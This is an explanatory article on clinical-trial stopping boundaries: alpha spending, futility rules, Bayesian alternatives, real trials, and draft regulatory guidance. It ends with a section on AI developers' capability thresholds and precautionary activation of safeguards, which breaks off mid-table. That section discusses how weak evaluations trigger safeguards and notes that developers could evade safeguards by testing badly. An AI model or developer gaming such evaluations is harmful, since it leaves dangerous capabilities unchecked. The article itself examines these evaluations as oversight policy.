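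These calculations reached doctors slowly. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page version that McPherson published for doctors in 1974, with one table of the inflated error rates and another of corrected thresholds. Testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level gives a false-positive rate of almost 20%. Using a 1.07% threshold for each test brings the rate back to 5%.

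### Three boundaries for the same 5%

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. A Z-score of 1.96 has a two-sided p-value of 5%, and a higher threshold requires a smaller p-value. Many sets of thresholds give an overall false-positive rate of 5%, so designers must choose how much of that 5% to allow at each analysis.

Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold, c, at every look. With two looks, c has to satisfy

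P(cross at look 1) + P(do not cross at look 1, then cross at look 2) = 5%.

The solution is 2.178, which corresponds to a p-value of 2.94%. The first look accounts for 2.94 percentage points of the permitted error and the second for the remaining 2.06. Splitting the 5% equally into two tests at 2.5% would be slightly too strict, because it ignores the overlap between the looks. For five looks, a computer solves the same kind of equation step by step and gives a threshold of 2.41.

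In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls with each look. The threshold at look k of K is c × √(K/k), and for five looks c is 2.04, so the threshold falls from 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Equivalently, the trial stops when the running total, Z*(1) + … + Z*(k), reaches 4.56 at any look. One group of patients would have to supply that whole total at the first look, but five groups have contributed to it by the fifth.

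The Haybittle-Peto boundary requires very strong evidence at every interim look and then uses the usual Z threshold of 1.96 at the final look. For the interim looks, *Sequential Analysis* uses a threshold of 3, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) uses a p-value of 0.1% (a Z of about 3.3), and DeMets and Lan use 3.5. The overall false positive rate is only approximately 5%. With an interim threshold of 3, each of the four interim looks can add at most 0.27 percentage points to the final look's 5%, so the total must be below 6.1%.

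| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 4.56 (0.0005%) | 3.00 (0.27%) |
| 2 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 3.23 (0.13%) | 3.00 (0.27%) |
| 3 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.63 (0.84%) | 3.00 (0.27%) |
| 4 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.28 (2.3%) | 3.00 (0.27%) |
| 5 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.04 (4.1%) | 1.96 (5%) |

The percentages are the p-values that match each threshold. They add up to more than 5% for Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming because the same trial can cross the threshold at more than one look.

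A hypothetical trial shows how much the choice of stopping boundary can matter. The new treatment does well in the first two groups of patients, but then its advantage fades.

| Look | Result from new group | Running total | Z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | All three boundaries let the trial continue |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 2.55 | Crosses Pocock |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.60 | 2.66 | Crosses O'Brien-Fleming |
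| 4 | 0.10 | 4.70 | 2.35 | Does not cross Haybittle-Peto |
| 5 | −0.50 | 4.20 | 1.88 | Does not cross Haybittle-Peto |

Under Pocock's boundary, the trial stops after two-fifths of the patients and its researchers announce that the treatment works. Under O'Brien and Fleming's, they announce it one look later. Under Haybittle-Peto, they continue to the end and find no significant difference. The data can't show which conclusion is right, because a chance run of good or bad outcomes can mimic a real effect or hide one. The boundaries only limit the false-positive rate over many trials, and that rate is about the same for all three.

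Under Pocock's boundary, a final Z of 2.2 (a p-value of 2.8%) is not significant, though it would be if nobody had looked at the data earlier. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* notes that many clinicians find this hard to accept. O'Brien and Fleming's last threshold is so close to 1.96 that the problem seldom arises.

Trials also have medical reasons to demand stronger evidence at the start. DeMets and Lan point out that the first patients may not resemble later ones, few deaths or other outcomes have occurred, and random assignment may not yet have balanced the groups. Gluud and Thorlund write that statisticians argued about the best boundary through the 1980s and 1990s, and that most came to favour conservative ones, such as O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto, only towards the end of that period.

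### Spending the permitted error

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries both require the number and spacing of looks at the data to be fixed in advance. Committees don't always keep to such a plan, because they meet when their members are free, patients join more slowly than expected, and a worrying result may lead to an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this by fixing how the permitted false-positive rate, called alpha, is used up over the trial, instead of fixing when researchers analyze the data. An alpha spending function states how much alpha they may have used by each time t, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the planned information collected so far. In a trial that compares average blood pressure, t is the share of planned patients measured, and in one that compares survival, it is the share of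 expected deaths that have occurred.

For an overall two-sided rate of 5%, the function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is

error spent by t = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It comes from a property of random walks. If a walk is equally likely to go up or down, the chance that it has reached a given height by time t is twice the chance that it is above that height at t, because half the walks that reach the height have dropped back below it. Counting both directions doubles the figure again, which gives the 4. The function that imitates Pocock's boundary is

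error spent by t = 5% × ln(1 + 1.718t).

Lan and DeMets chose this one for its simplicity and because its thresholds come out close to Pocock's.

| Share of information collected | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.31% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 0.76% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Halfway through, a trial has used about 6% of its budget under the first function and 62% under the second.

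At the first look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm equals the error the function allows by then. At the second look, the statistician sets a new threshold so that the chance of crossing it, without having crossed the first, equals the additional error allowed since the first look. Each calculation uses only the looks so far, so nobody needs to know how many more there will be.

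*Lab 5 rmarkdown*, a set of worked examples for statistics students, shows how a trial's thresholds change when a committee adds an interim analysis. The original plan has analyses at 20%, 50% and 100% of the information, spreads the allowed false-positive risk evenly over time, and uses thresholds of 2.58, 2.38 and 2.14. After the second analysis, the committee decides to add one at 75%. The first two thresholds stay the same, the new analysis has a threshold of 2.32, and the final threshold rises to 2.24 because the added analysis uses some of the risk reserved for the final one.

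The O'Brien-Fleming type function sets extremely high early thresholds, such as 4.90 at the first of five looks at the data. Lan and DeMets suggest capping the early thresholds at about 3.5, which hardly changes the later ones. In their example, a cap lowers the first threshold from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91 and leaves the other three unchanged.

A committee could abuse this freedom by scheduling an extra look whenever the result comes close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that someone trying their hardest to cheat could double the false-positive rate with some spending functions, but that with the commonly used ones, even deliberate attempts raised it no more than could reasonably happen by accident. The function still has to be chosen before the data come in, because a committee that could switch from one type to the other halfway through could lower its threshold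 when that suited the result.

### What the looks cost

If researchers add interim looks without enlarging a trial, they lose some power, which is the chance of detecting a treatment that works as well as they hope. A trial with 90% power and a single analysis would have roughly 89% with five O'Brien-Fleming looks and 84% with five Pocock looks. The Pocock design would therefore miss about 16% of such treatments, up from 10% with a single analysis.

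Enrolling more patients can restore the power. The next table compares designs with 90% power and five looks, for a trial that would need 1,000 patients with only one analysis. The maximum sample sizes and the chances of stopping come from *Lab 5 rmarkdown*, and the average sample sizes follow from them.

| | One analysis | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible trial | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,210 |
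| Average size if the treatment works as hoped | 1,000 | 750 | 690 |
| Average size if it has no effect | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,180 |
| Chance of stopping at the first look if it works | None | 0.1% | 21% |
| Chance of stopping by the second look | None | 13% | 47% |
| Chance of stopping by the third look | None | 47% | 67% |
| Chance of stopping by the fourth look | None | 75% | 81% |

Trials that use Pocock's boundary need the fewest patients when the treatment works and the most when it doesn't. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary adds almost no patients in the worst case and still reduces the number needed by a quarter on average. It suits a sponsor who has to raise the money for the largest possible trial before starting. Pocock's makes more sense if the treatment might have a very large effect, because nobody would want to withhold such a treatment for long.

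Planning more analyses of the data increases a trial's maximum size only slowly. For a trial that uses Pocock's boundary to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% power, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a maximum of 168 patients with one analysis, 184 with two, 200 with five and 220 with ten.

Stata's *GSD intro*, a manual for statistical software, points out that stopping a trial early achieves less when outcomes take a long time to appear. If patients join within a year but researchers need five years to learn who survived, every patient will have joined before the first useful look at the data.

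### Lower bars for harm

The boundaries described so far are symmetrical, so stopping a trial because the treatment is worse requires as much evidence as stopping it because the treatment is better. Lan and DeMets argued that a trial against a placebo should have a different lower boundary. Such a trial tests whether the treatment helps, and nobody needs to prove that the treatment does harm before withdrawing it.

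The difference is largest at the first look. Suppose 40 patients have died by the first of five looks in a trial with two equal groups. Z is approximately the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total deaths. Under a symmetrical O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the committee would stop for harm only if at least 35 of the 40 deaths were in the new-treatment group. With a harm threshold of 1.96, it would stop at 27, and few committees would want to wait for 35.

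If the threshold for harm is 1.96 at all five looks, a treatment with no effect has about a 7% chance of causing a false alarm for harm. This error does much less damage than a false claim of benefit, because patients lose only a useless treatment. Abandoning a treatment that works would be worse, but it is rare. If the treatment works as hoped and the trial has 90% power, the chance of crossing the harm threshold is about three in 10,000 at the first look and even smaller at later ones. The cost-loss rule therefore supports a lower threshold for harm than for benefit. The argument is weaker when the treatment is already in wide use, since a false alarm for harm could then lead doctors to stop prescribing something useful.

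### Stopping because success is unlikely

A futility boundary stops a trial that probably won't show a benefit. Stopping early frees patients and money for other research, but it produces a missed alarm if the treatment would have succeeded.

One common measure is conditional power, the chance that the trial will end with a significant benefit given the results so far. Suppose the two groups are exactly level halfway through a trial with 90% power. On a scale where the final total has to reach 1.96 for a significant benefit, the second half would add 1.62 on average if the treatment is as good as the designers hoped, with a standard deviation of 0.71. To reach 1.96, the second half must be about half a standard deviation better than that average, which has a 32% chance, compared with 0.3% if the treatment has no effect. The decision to stop can therefore depend more on which effect the committee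 assumes than on the data. If Z is −1 at the halfway point, the chance is only 7% even on the hopeful assumption, and the case for stopping is much stronger.

*Alternatives to the standard Fleming, Harrington, and O'Brien futility boundary* describes another method, a popular rule under which the committee stops the trial once the data contradict the hoped-for benefit at a fixed p-value, often 0.5%. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that designers can also use a beta spending function, which works like alpha spending but distributes the permitted rate of missed alarms.

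A futility boundary can be binding or non-binding. If it is binding, statisticians assume that the committee will always obey it. Stopping for futility prevents some false positives, because some useless treatments that start badly would later have crossed the benefit boundary by luck. The benefit threshold can therefore be slightly lower, but if the committee ignores the futility rule and continues the trial, the false-positive rate may exceed 5%. If the boundary is non-binding, statisticians calculate the benefit threshold as if there were no futility rule, so the committee can continue without that risk. According to Stata's manual, this requires a slightly larger trial.

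Making a futility boundary non-binding can raise the final threshold very little compared with a binding one. Suppose a trial has a single futility check halfway, which stops it if the new treatment is behind. Without that check, only one in 80 false claims of benefit would come from a trial that was behind at halfway, so treating the check as binding would lower the final threshold only from 1.960 to about 1.955. A stricter futility rule would lower the threshold more, but committees do overrule these boundaries, and DeMets and Lan say that nobody should treat them as absolute rules, so a non-binding boundary is usually the safer choice.

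The shape of the boundary also affects whether a trial stops for futility. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a myeloma trial and found that a Pocock-type design would have stopped it for futility at the second interim analysis, whereas an O'Brien-Fleming design would have let it continue.

### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians reject the correction entirely. They argue that 200 patients' results are the same evidence whether a committee looked at them once or ten times, so the number of looks should not affect the conclusions. Anscombe (1963) made an early version of this argument in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same name. He held that long-run error rates were the wrong basis for interpreting an experiment, and that researchers should follow the likelihood principle, under which only the probability of the observed data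 under each hypothesis matters.

In a Bayesian trial, researchers start with a prior, a statement of how plausible each size of effect is before the trial, and update it as results arrive. They might stop when the probability that one treatment is better reaches 97.5%. With a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally plausible, this happens when Z reaches 1.96, so the rule is the same as testing at the 5% level at each look. With five looks, a trial of a treatment with no effect has a 14% chance of a false alarm.

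Bayesians can reply that a doctor reading the result needs the false alarm ratio, which is the share of claims that are wrong, rather than the false-positive rate of 14%. If the prior is right, no more than 2.5% of the claims made at 97.5% certainty will be wrong, however often the committee looks.

This is a good answer if the prior is right, but a flat prior is plainly wrong for most treatments because it makes enormous effects more plausible than small ones. A sceptical prior is more realistic. If it has the weight of one extra group of patients who showed no effect, the threshold at look k becomes 1.96 × √((k + 1)/k). This boundary falls from 2.77 at the first look to 2.15 at the fifth, without any correction for repeated looks.

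Choosing how sceptical to make the prior is difficult. With this prior, the invented trial would stop at the second look, because Z is 2.55 and the threshold is 2.40. With a prior that had the weight of all five groups, the threshold there would be 3.67 and the trial would never stop early. Designers can calculate the false-positive rate of a Bayesian rule and strengthen the prior until the rate is 5%, but the prior then reflects the error rate they wanted as much as their beliefs about the treatment.

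### Where the 5% comes from

These calculations give no reason to set the total at 5%. Lan and DeMets describe alpha as "the predetermined significance level", and their method works equally well for 1% or 20%.

The figure is a convention from long before interim analyses. The British statistician Ronald Fisher popularised it in his 1925 textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, where he called one in 20 a convenient limit for judging a result significant. It was convenient partly because it corresponds to almost exactly two standard deviations. Scientists had already used a similar rule, three "probable errors", which is also about two standard deviations. Fisher did not derive the limit from the consequences of being wrong, and he accepted that others might prefer one in 50 or one in 100.

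Stopping boundaries that hold the false positive rate at 5% do not fix the false alarm ratio, the share of claimed benefits that are false, because it also depends on how many of the tested treatments work. Suppose one in five works and each trial has 90% power. Of 1,000 trials, 200 test an effective treatment, and 180 of those detect the benefit. The other 800 produce about 20 false claims of benefit, because half of the 5% consists of false claims of harm. About 10% of the claims of benefit are then false. If only one treatment in 50 works, the same boundaries produce 18 true claims of benefit and about 25 false ones, so about 58% are false.

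The cost-loss rule suggests that the permitted false positive rate should vary with the disease. Doubling the rate from 5% to 10% lowers the threshold for a single analysis from 1.96 to 1.645 and raises the power from 90% to 94.5%. If one treatment in five works, 1,000 trials would then find nine additional effective treatments and make 20 additional false claims of benefit. The change is worthwhile if missing an effective treatment is more than about 2.2 times as bad as adopting a useless one. That seems likely for a fatal disease with no existing treatment and unlikely for a mild one that a cheap drug already controls, but the convention is 5% for both.

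## How stopping boundaries have worked in actual trials

A stopping boundary limits false positives only if the trial's independent committee acts on it. This committee, usually called a data and safety monitoring board, advises the sponsor. The boundary covers only a test statistic, but the board also sees side effects, other outcomes and the results of other trials. Boards have sometimes stopped trials for reasons the boundary didn't include, and sometimes let them continue despite striking early results.

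### A heart drug that crossed at the sixth look

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial tested whether propranolol, a drug that slows the heart, prevents deaths after a heart attack. It enrolled 3,837 patients, and its board planned seven looks at the data with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

| Look | Z | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| October 1979 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| March 1980 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
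| October 1980 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| April 1981 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| October 1981 | 2.82 | 2.23 |
| June 1982 (planned) | None | 2.06 |

Applying the usual threshold of 1.96 at every look would have stopped the trial in October 1979. Z then barely changed for 18 months, while the trial's own threshold fell towards it. At the sixth look Z rose well above that threshold, and the board recommended stopping, about nine months early. Pocock's boundary, a constant threshold of about 2.49 for seven looks, would have stopped the trial at the same meeting.

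The board also considered whether the result could still be reversed. If the looks had been equally spaced and propranolol had done nothing for the rest of the trial, the final result would still have had about a 93% chance of being significant. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* lists two 1981 trials of similar drugs. In one, 13.3% of patients died on timolol and 21.9% on placebo. In the other, 5.7% died on metoprolol and 8.9% on placebo. These results made it quite believable that propranolol also saved lives.

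In the end, 7.2% of the propranolol patients and 9.8% of the placebo patients died, a difference of about 50 deaths. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* gives the p-value as below 0.5%. The trial had finished enrolling by October 1981, so the early stop benefited patients still taking placebo and heart attack patients elsewhere.

### Two trials that stopped for harm

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress frequent extra heartbeats, believing this would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by comparing encainide, flecainide and moricizine with placebo, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the trial began in 1987, two years after American regulators approved flecainide.

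The investigators expected the drugs to help and had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. Before seeing any results, the board asked for a boundary for harm as well. By the end of March 1989, the figures for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths or cardiac arrests from abnormal heart rhythm | 33 | 9 |
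| Deaths from any cause | 56 | 22 |

These results crossed the boundary for harm, and the investigators stopped both drugs in April. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as intended, but more than doubled the death rate. A follow-up trial of moricizine also stopped early because of deaths.

The difference in deaths and arrests gives a Z of about 3.7. A symmetrical O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires 4.56 at the first of five looks, so a board with that rule would have had to overrule it or wait for more deaths. Waiting would have been especially harmful because doctors were already prescribing the drugs to patients outside the trial.

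The Women's Health Initiative trial of oestrogen plus progestin was harder to judge because the treatment lowered the risk of some diseases and raised the risk of others. It randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the hormones or placebo, mainly to learn whether the hormones prevented heart disease. Breast cancer was the main outcome for monitoring harm, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*. The board also had boundaries for several other diseases and a "global index" that counted the first serious event of any monitored kind.

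In 2000 and 2001, the board recommended telling the women that protection against heart disease no longer looked likely. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that the trial continued because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. At the look in May 2002, Z for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the threshold of 2.32. Z for the global index was 1.62, also in the direction of harm. The board recommended stopping, and the trial ended in July after an average of 5.6 years of treatment instead of the planned 8.5.

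This evidence was weaker than a Z of 3.19 suggests. *State of the evidence 2017* gives the increase in breast cancer risk as 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 59%. The monitoring statistic was stronger because it gave more weight to later cancers, on the assumption that hormones would take years to cause cancer. Adjusting for the repeated looks at the data and the many outcomes widened the interval, which then ran from a 17% decrease to a 92% increase.

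The board therefore relied on the whole pattern of results. Heart attacks, strokes, blood clots and breast cancers were all more common with the hormones, and the reductions in hip fractures and bowel cancers did not make up for them. The global index was only partly independent evidence, because it included the breast cancers. But healthy women were taking the hormones to prevent disease, so even fairly weak evidence of net harm was a good reason to stop.

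### The vaccine trial that dropped its first look

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial used a Bayesian rule. At each interim look, the vaccine would be judged successful if there was more than a 99.5% probability that it prevented at least 30% of cases. At the final analysis, the threshold was 98.6%. Because the vaccine and placebo groups were about the same size, the result depended on how many of the cases were in the vaccine group.

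| Total cases | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Efficacy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 77% |
| 62 | 15 | 68% |
| 92 | 25 | 63% |
| 120 | 35 | 59% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52% |

In late October 2020, the trial had not reached 32 cases, according to Bloomberg News' *Pfizer COVID vaccine trial hasn't reached analysis milestone*. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced on 9 November that they had dropped the 32-case look after discussions with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, and had moved the first look to at least 62 cases. By the time the discussions ended, there were 94. The board analysed those on 8 November and found efficacy above 90%, which means at most eight of the 94 cases were in the vaccine group, compared with the roughly 25 that the rule would have allowed.

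The dropped interim analysis would almost certainly have given the same answer. Healio's *Pfizer, BioNTech ‘within days’ of submitting COVID-19 vaccine to FDA* (2020) reports a final efficacy of 95%. At that efficacy, only one or two of the first 32 cases would be in the vaccine group. Dropping the analysis could not increase the false-positive rate, because it removed a chance to claim success and did not change the other thresholds.

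It also didn't delay the vaccine much, if at all. The analysis of 94 cases came less than two weeks after Bloomberg's report. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose before it would consider emergency authorisation, and the companies expected to have that only in the third week of November, according to MLO's *Pfizer and Biontech report COVID-19 vaccine candidate achieved promising results*. A success at 32 cases could have made headlines around the presidential election on 3 November, but it could not have led to an earlier application.

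This trial continued after crossing the boundary. Kresge and Griffin (2020) reported that it would run to 164 cases, and the companies planned to follow participants for two more years. Crossing the boundary allowed the companies to claim that the vaccine worked, but they had to meet the safety requirement before they could apply to use it.

### Why boards treat boundaries as guides

A boundary usually covers one outcome, but a board has to decide whether a treatment does more good than harm. A drug can cross its boundary for preventing heart attacks while causing dangerous bleeding. A drug can also cause several moderate harms that together outweigh its benefits without crossing any boundary.

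The second Women's Health Initiative hormone trial, which tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, stopped without crossing any boundary. By early 2004, strokes had increased, heart disease had not fallen, and the board was divided over whether to continue. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, ended it after 6.8 years. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* attributes the decision to the strokes and the lack of protection for the heart. Breast cancer, which had triggered the stop in the first trial, was less common among women taking oestrogen alone than among those on placebo.

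Boards may also continue a trial because a result looks too good to be true. Wheatley and Clayton (2003) describe a British leukaemia trial in which an extra course of chemotherapy seemed at one point to halve the risk of death. The committee thought so large an effect was implausible and let the trial run, and the benefit later disappeared. The committee was informally applying the sceptical prior from the Bayesian argument, based on its knowledge of what chemotherapy usually achieves.

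Some trials set few or no formal boundaries. The ARISE FLUIDS trial, which compares treatments for sepsis, planned one look at the data after 500 patients and would treat a p-value of 0.5% as a sign of benefit. It had no preset rule for safety or futility, according to *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*. The board of WHISH, a trial of physical activity in older women, chose to have no formal boundary for benefit or futility in heart disease. *Women’s Health Initiative Strong and Healthy Pragmatic Physical Activity Intervention Trial* explains that the board expected exercise to help and thought a definitive answer would be worth more than an early, less clear one.

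Most of this freedom doesn't weaken the protection against false positives. If a board continues a trial after it crosses its boundary for benefit, the treatment has to pass again later, so a useless one is no more likely to succeed. Stopping early for harm or futility produces no false claim of benefit. The protection fails only if a board stops a trial that hasn't crossed the boundary and the sponsor then claims a benefit. Boundaries for benefit can therefore be strict requirements for claiming a benefit, even though they are only advice about when to stop.

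But when a board uses its judgment to wait for more evidence, some patients stay on the worse treatment. If the board can always find a reason to continue, the trial has no real boundary. Setting the threshold in advance at least forces the board to explain any departure from it.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate?

A trial stops for benefit when its results look unusually good, which may be partly due to luck. In a trial with 90% power and five looks, crossing an O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the first look requires an apparent effect more than three times as large as the one the trial was designed to detect. Unless the true effect is that large, a trial that stops there will overestimate it.

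*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel, Montori and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times the relative risk in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have found a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. The difference in relative risk was about as large whether or not the stopped trials had used a formal stopping rule, and the largest differences were in trials that stopped with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths.

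Statisticians including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected to comparing trials that stopped early with those that didn't. Grouping trials this way partly sorts them by their results. Lucky trials tend to stop early, which leaves too many unlucky ones in the other group, so the two groups would differ even if every trial tested the same treatment.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose 1,000 identical trials test a treatment that works exactly as well as hoped. Each trial has 90% power and one interim look halfway through, with an O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 2.80.

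| | Number of trials | Average estimate compared with the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop halfway | 307 | 50% too high |
| Run to the end | 693 | 11% too low |
| All trials, counted equally | 1,000 | 8% too high |
| All trials, weighted by number of patients | 1,000 | Correct |

Comparing the first two groups would make the stopped trials' effect look 69% larger, although they exaggerate it by only 50%. A cautious reviewer who left out the stopped trials would get an estimate that is too low. Schou and Marschner (2013) likewise concluded that, in reviews that pool many trials, leaving out those that stopped early biases the result downwards, while including them causes essentially no bias.

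An unbiased comparison would sort trials by something fixed before the results came in. Researchers could compare all the trials that had a stopping rule, including those that never stopped early, with all the trials that had none. They could also compare each stopped trial with later trials of the same question, if the decision to run those trials did not depend on how convincing the first result was. This second comparison is hard to arrange because doctors are often unwilling to give anyone a placebo after a trial stops for benefit.

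The objection is correct, but it probably explains only part of the gap. In the example, if the completed trials found a 20% cut in deaths, the stopped ones would find about 31%, a ratio of 0.86 rather than 0.71. Many of the 424 completed trials may also have had no stopping rule, in which case selection would not have lowered their estimates. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from trials that stopped after very few events.

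Bassler and colleagues' result also matters to a doctor who has only one stopped trial to go on. Pooling would correct the error, but the doctor has no other trials to pool, so the estimated benefit is still too high on average. This matters most when the size of the benefit affects the decision, for example because the drug is expensive or has serious side effects. It mattered very little for the COVID-19 vaccine, whose efficacy was so far above the threshold that the trial would have crossed it without luck.

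### What regulators want fixed in advance

The main international guideline on these designs is E20, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies. The ICH endorsed a draft in June 2025, and the FDA, the American regulator, published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It covers late-stage trials that may change course based on interim results, including any trial that can stop early. It was still a draft after the ICH's June 2026 meeting. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* reports that the guideline adopted there was a different one, and that the next assembly is in November 2026.

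Under the draft, a sponsor has to specify the following before the trial starts:

- the number and timing of interim analyses
- the rule for stopping or changing the trial
- the statistical methods for the interim and final analyses
- how the sponsor will keep interim results confidential

The sponsor must choose boundaries for benefit that control the false-positive rate, but the timing of looks can shift slightly to fit the board's meetings. For futility, the draft recommends non-binding rules, because boards may need to weigh safety and other outcomes. It also limits how early a trial can stop for benefit, because there must be enough patients and follow-up to judge safety, citing preventive vaccines as an example.

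Under the draft ICH E20 guideline, sponsors should plan methods to adjust for the bias that early stopping can introduce into estimates. They should also report two sets of results if more data arrive between the decisive interim analysis and the end of the trial. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies mostly praised the draft, but some objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than an ordinary one.

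The ICH's members have not fully agreed on Bayesian methods, and in E20 the ICH asks for comments on when to allow them. In January 2026, the US FDA issued its own draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). There, the FDA also expects sponsors to fix the criteria for success in advance.

E20 requires each trial to specify a limit on false positives but doesn't set the number. In June 2026, the FDA proposed more flexibility over the usual limit. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a one-sided p-value above 2.5%, half the conventional 5%, may be acceptable in some circumstances. The 2.5% threshold may also be too lenient when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

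The same draft moves the default from two successful trials towards one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on related drugs or on how the drug works. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5% level, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. To make the new standard as strict as the old one, the confirmatory evidence would have to rule out 39 of every 40 useless drugs that pass the single trial.

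The threshold needed to limit false claims of benefit depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested drugs that work. If one drug in five works and trials have 90% power, about 10% of the benefits claimed at the usual threshold are false. If only one in 50 works, keeping that share at 10% would require a one-sided threshold of about 0.2%.

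## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. In 2025, both companies began applying such safeguards to some new models without requiring proof that the models had reached a threshold, because their tests could not show that the models were safe.

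### From a named danger to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

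OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can test for that directly, so OpenAI uses substitutes such as hacking exercises and questions about failed laboratory procedures. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. A group of senior staff then weighs the scores against other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

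Developers can make this trigger more sensitive by lowering the test score that raises concern or by requiring less proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, lowered the score by including a safety margin. A model needed stronger safeguards if it reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was, in the company's words, "sufficiently far below" the threshold. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a correct answer, so that a cautious model does not seem less capable than it is.

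The standard of proof is less clearly defined. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, without stating how sure the company has to be. In practice, both companies have acted when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, an approach called precautionary activation.

### Why weak tests set off the alarm

Under the "cannot rule out" standard, either a capable model or a poor test can trigger a safeguard. Suppose danger begins at a true score of 50 on some test, and the developer allows a margin of two standard errors in either direction.

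| Test | Safeguards start at this score if the developer must rule out danger | Safeguards start at this score if somebody must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| Precise (standard error of 5) | 40 | 60 |
| Weak (standard error of 20) | 10 | 90 |

If somebody had to prove that a model was safe, a model that scored 30 would need extra safeguards after the weak test but not after the precise one. If somebody had to prove that it was dangerous instead, a model that scored 70 would need extra safeguards after the precise test but not after the weak one.

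The best argument for the "cannot rule out" standard is that developers design many of their own tests. If they had to add safeguards only after danger was proven, they could avoid them by testing badly. The "cannot rule out" standard gives them a reason to test well, because better testing can let them avoid unnecessary safeguards. That incentive disappears when the safeguards cost less than a good test, since the developer can then switch them on without finding out whether the model needed them.

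Taken literally, the standard would also apply to every model, because no test can exclude danger completely. Developers must have in mind some probability below which they count danger as ruled out. Under the cost-loss rule, that probability should be low if the safeguards impose little burden and the possible harm is enormous.

The two companies have made the following decisions under this standard or close to it.

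| Date | Model | Threshold | The developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's ASL-3, for weapons | Could not rule it out |
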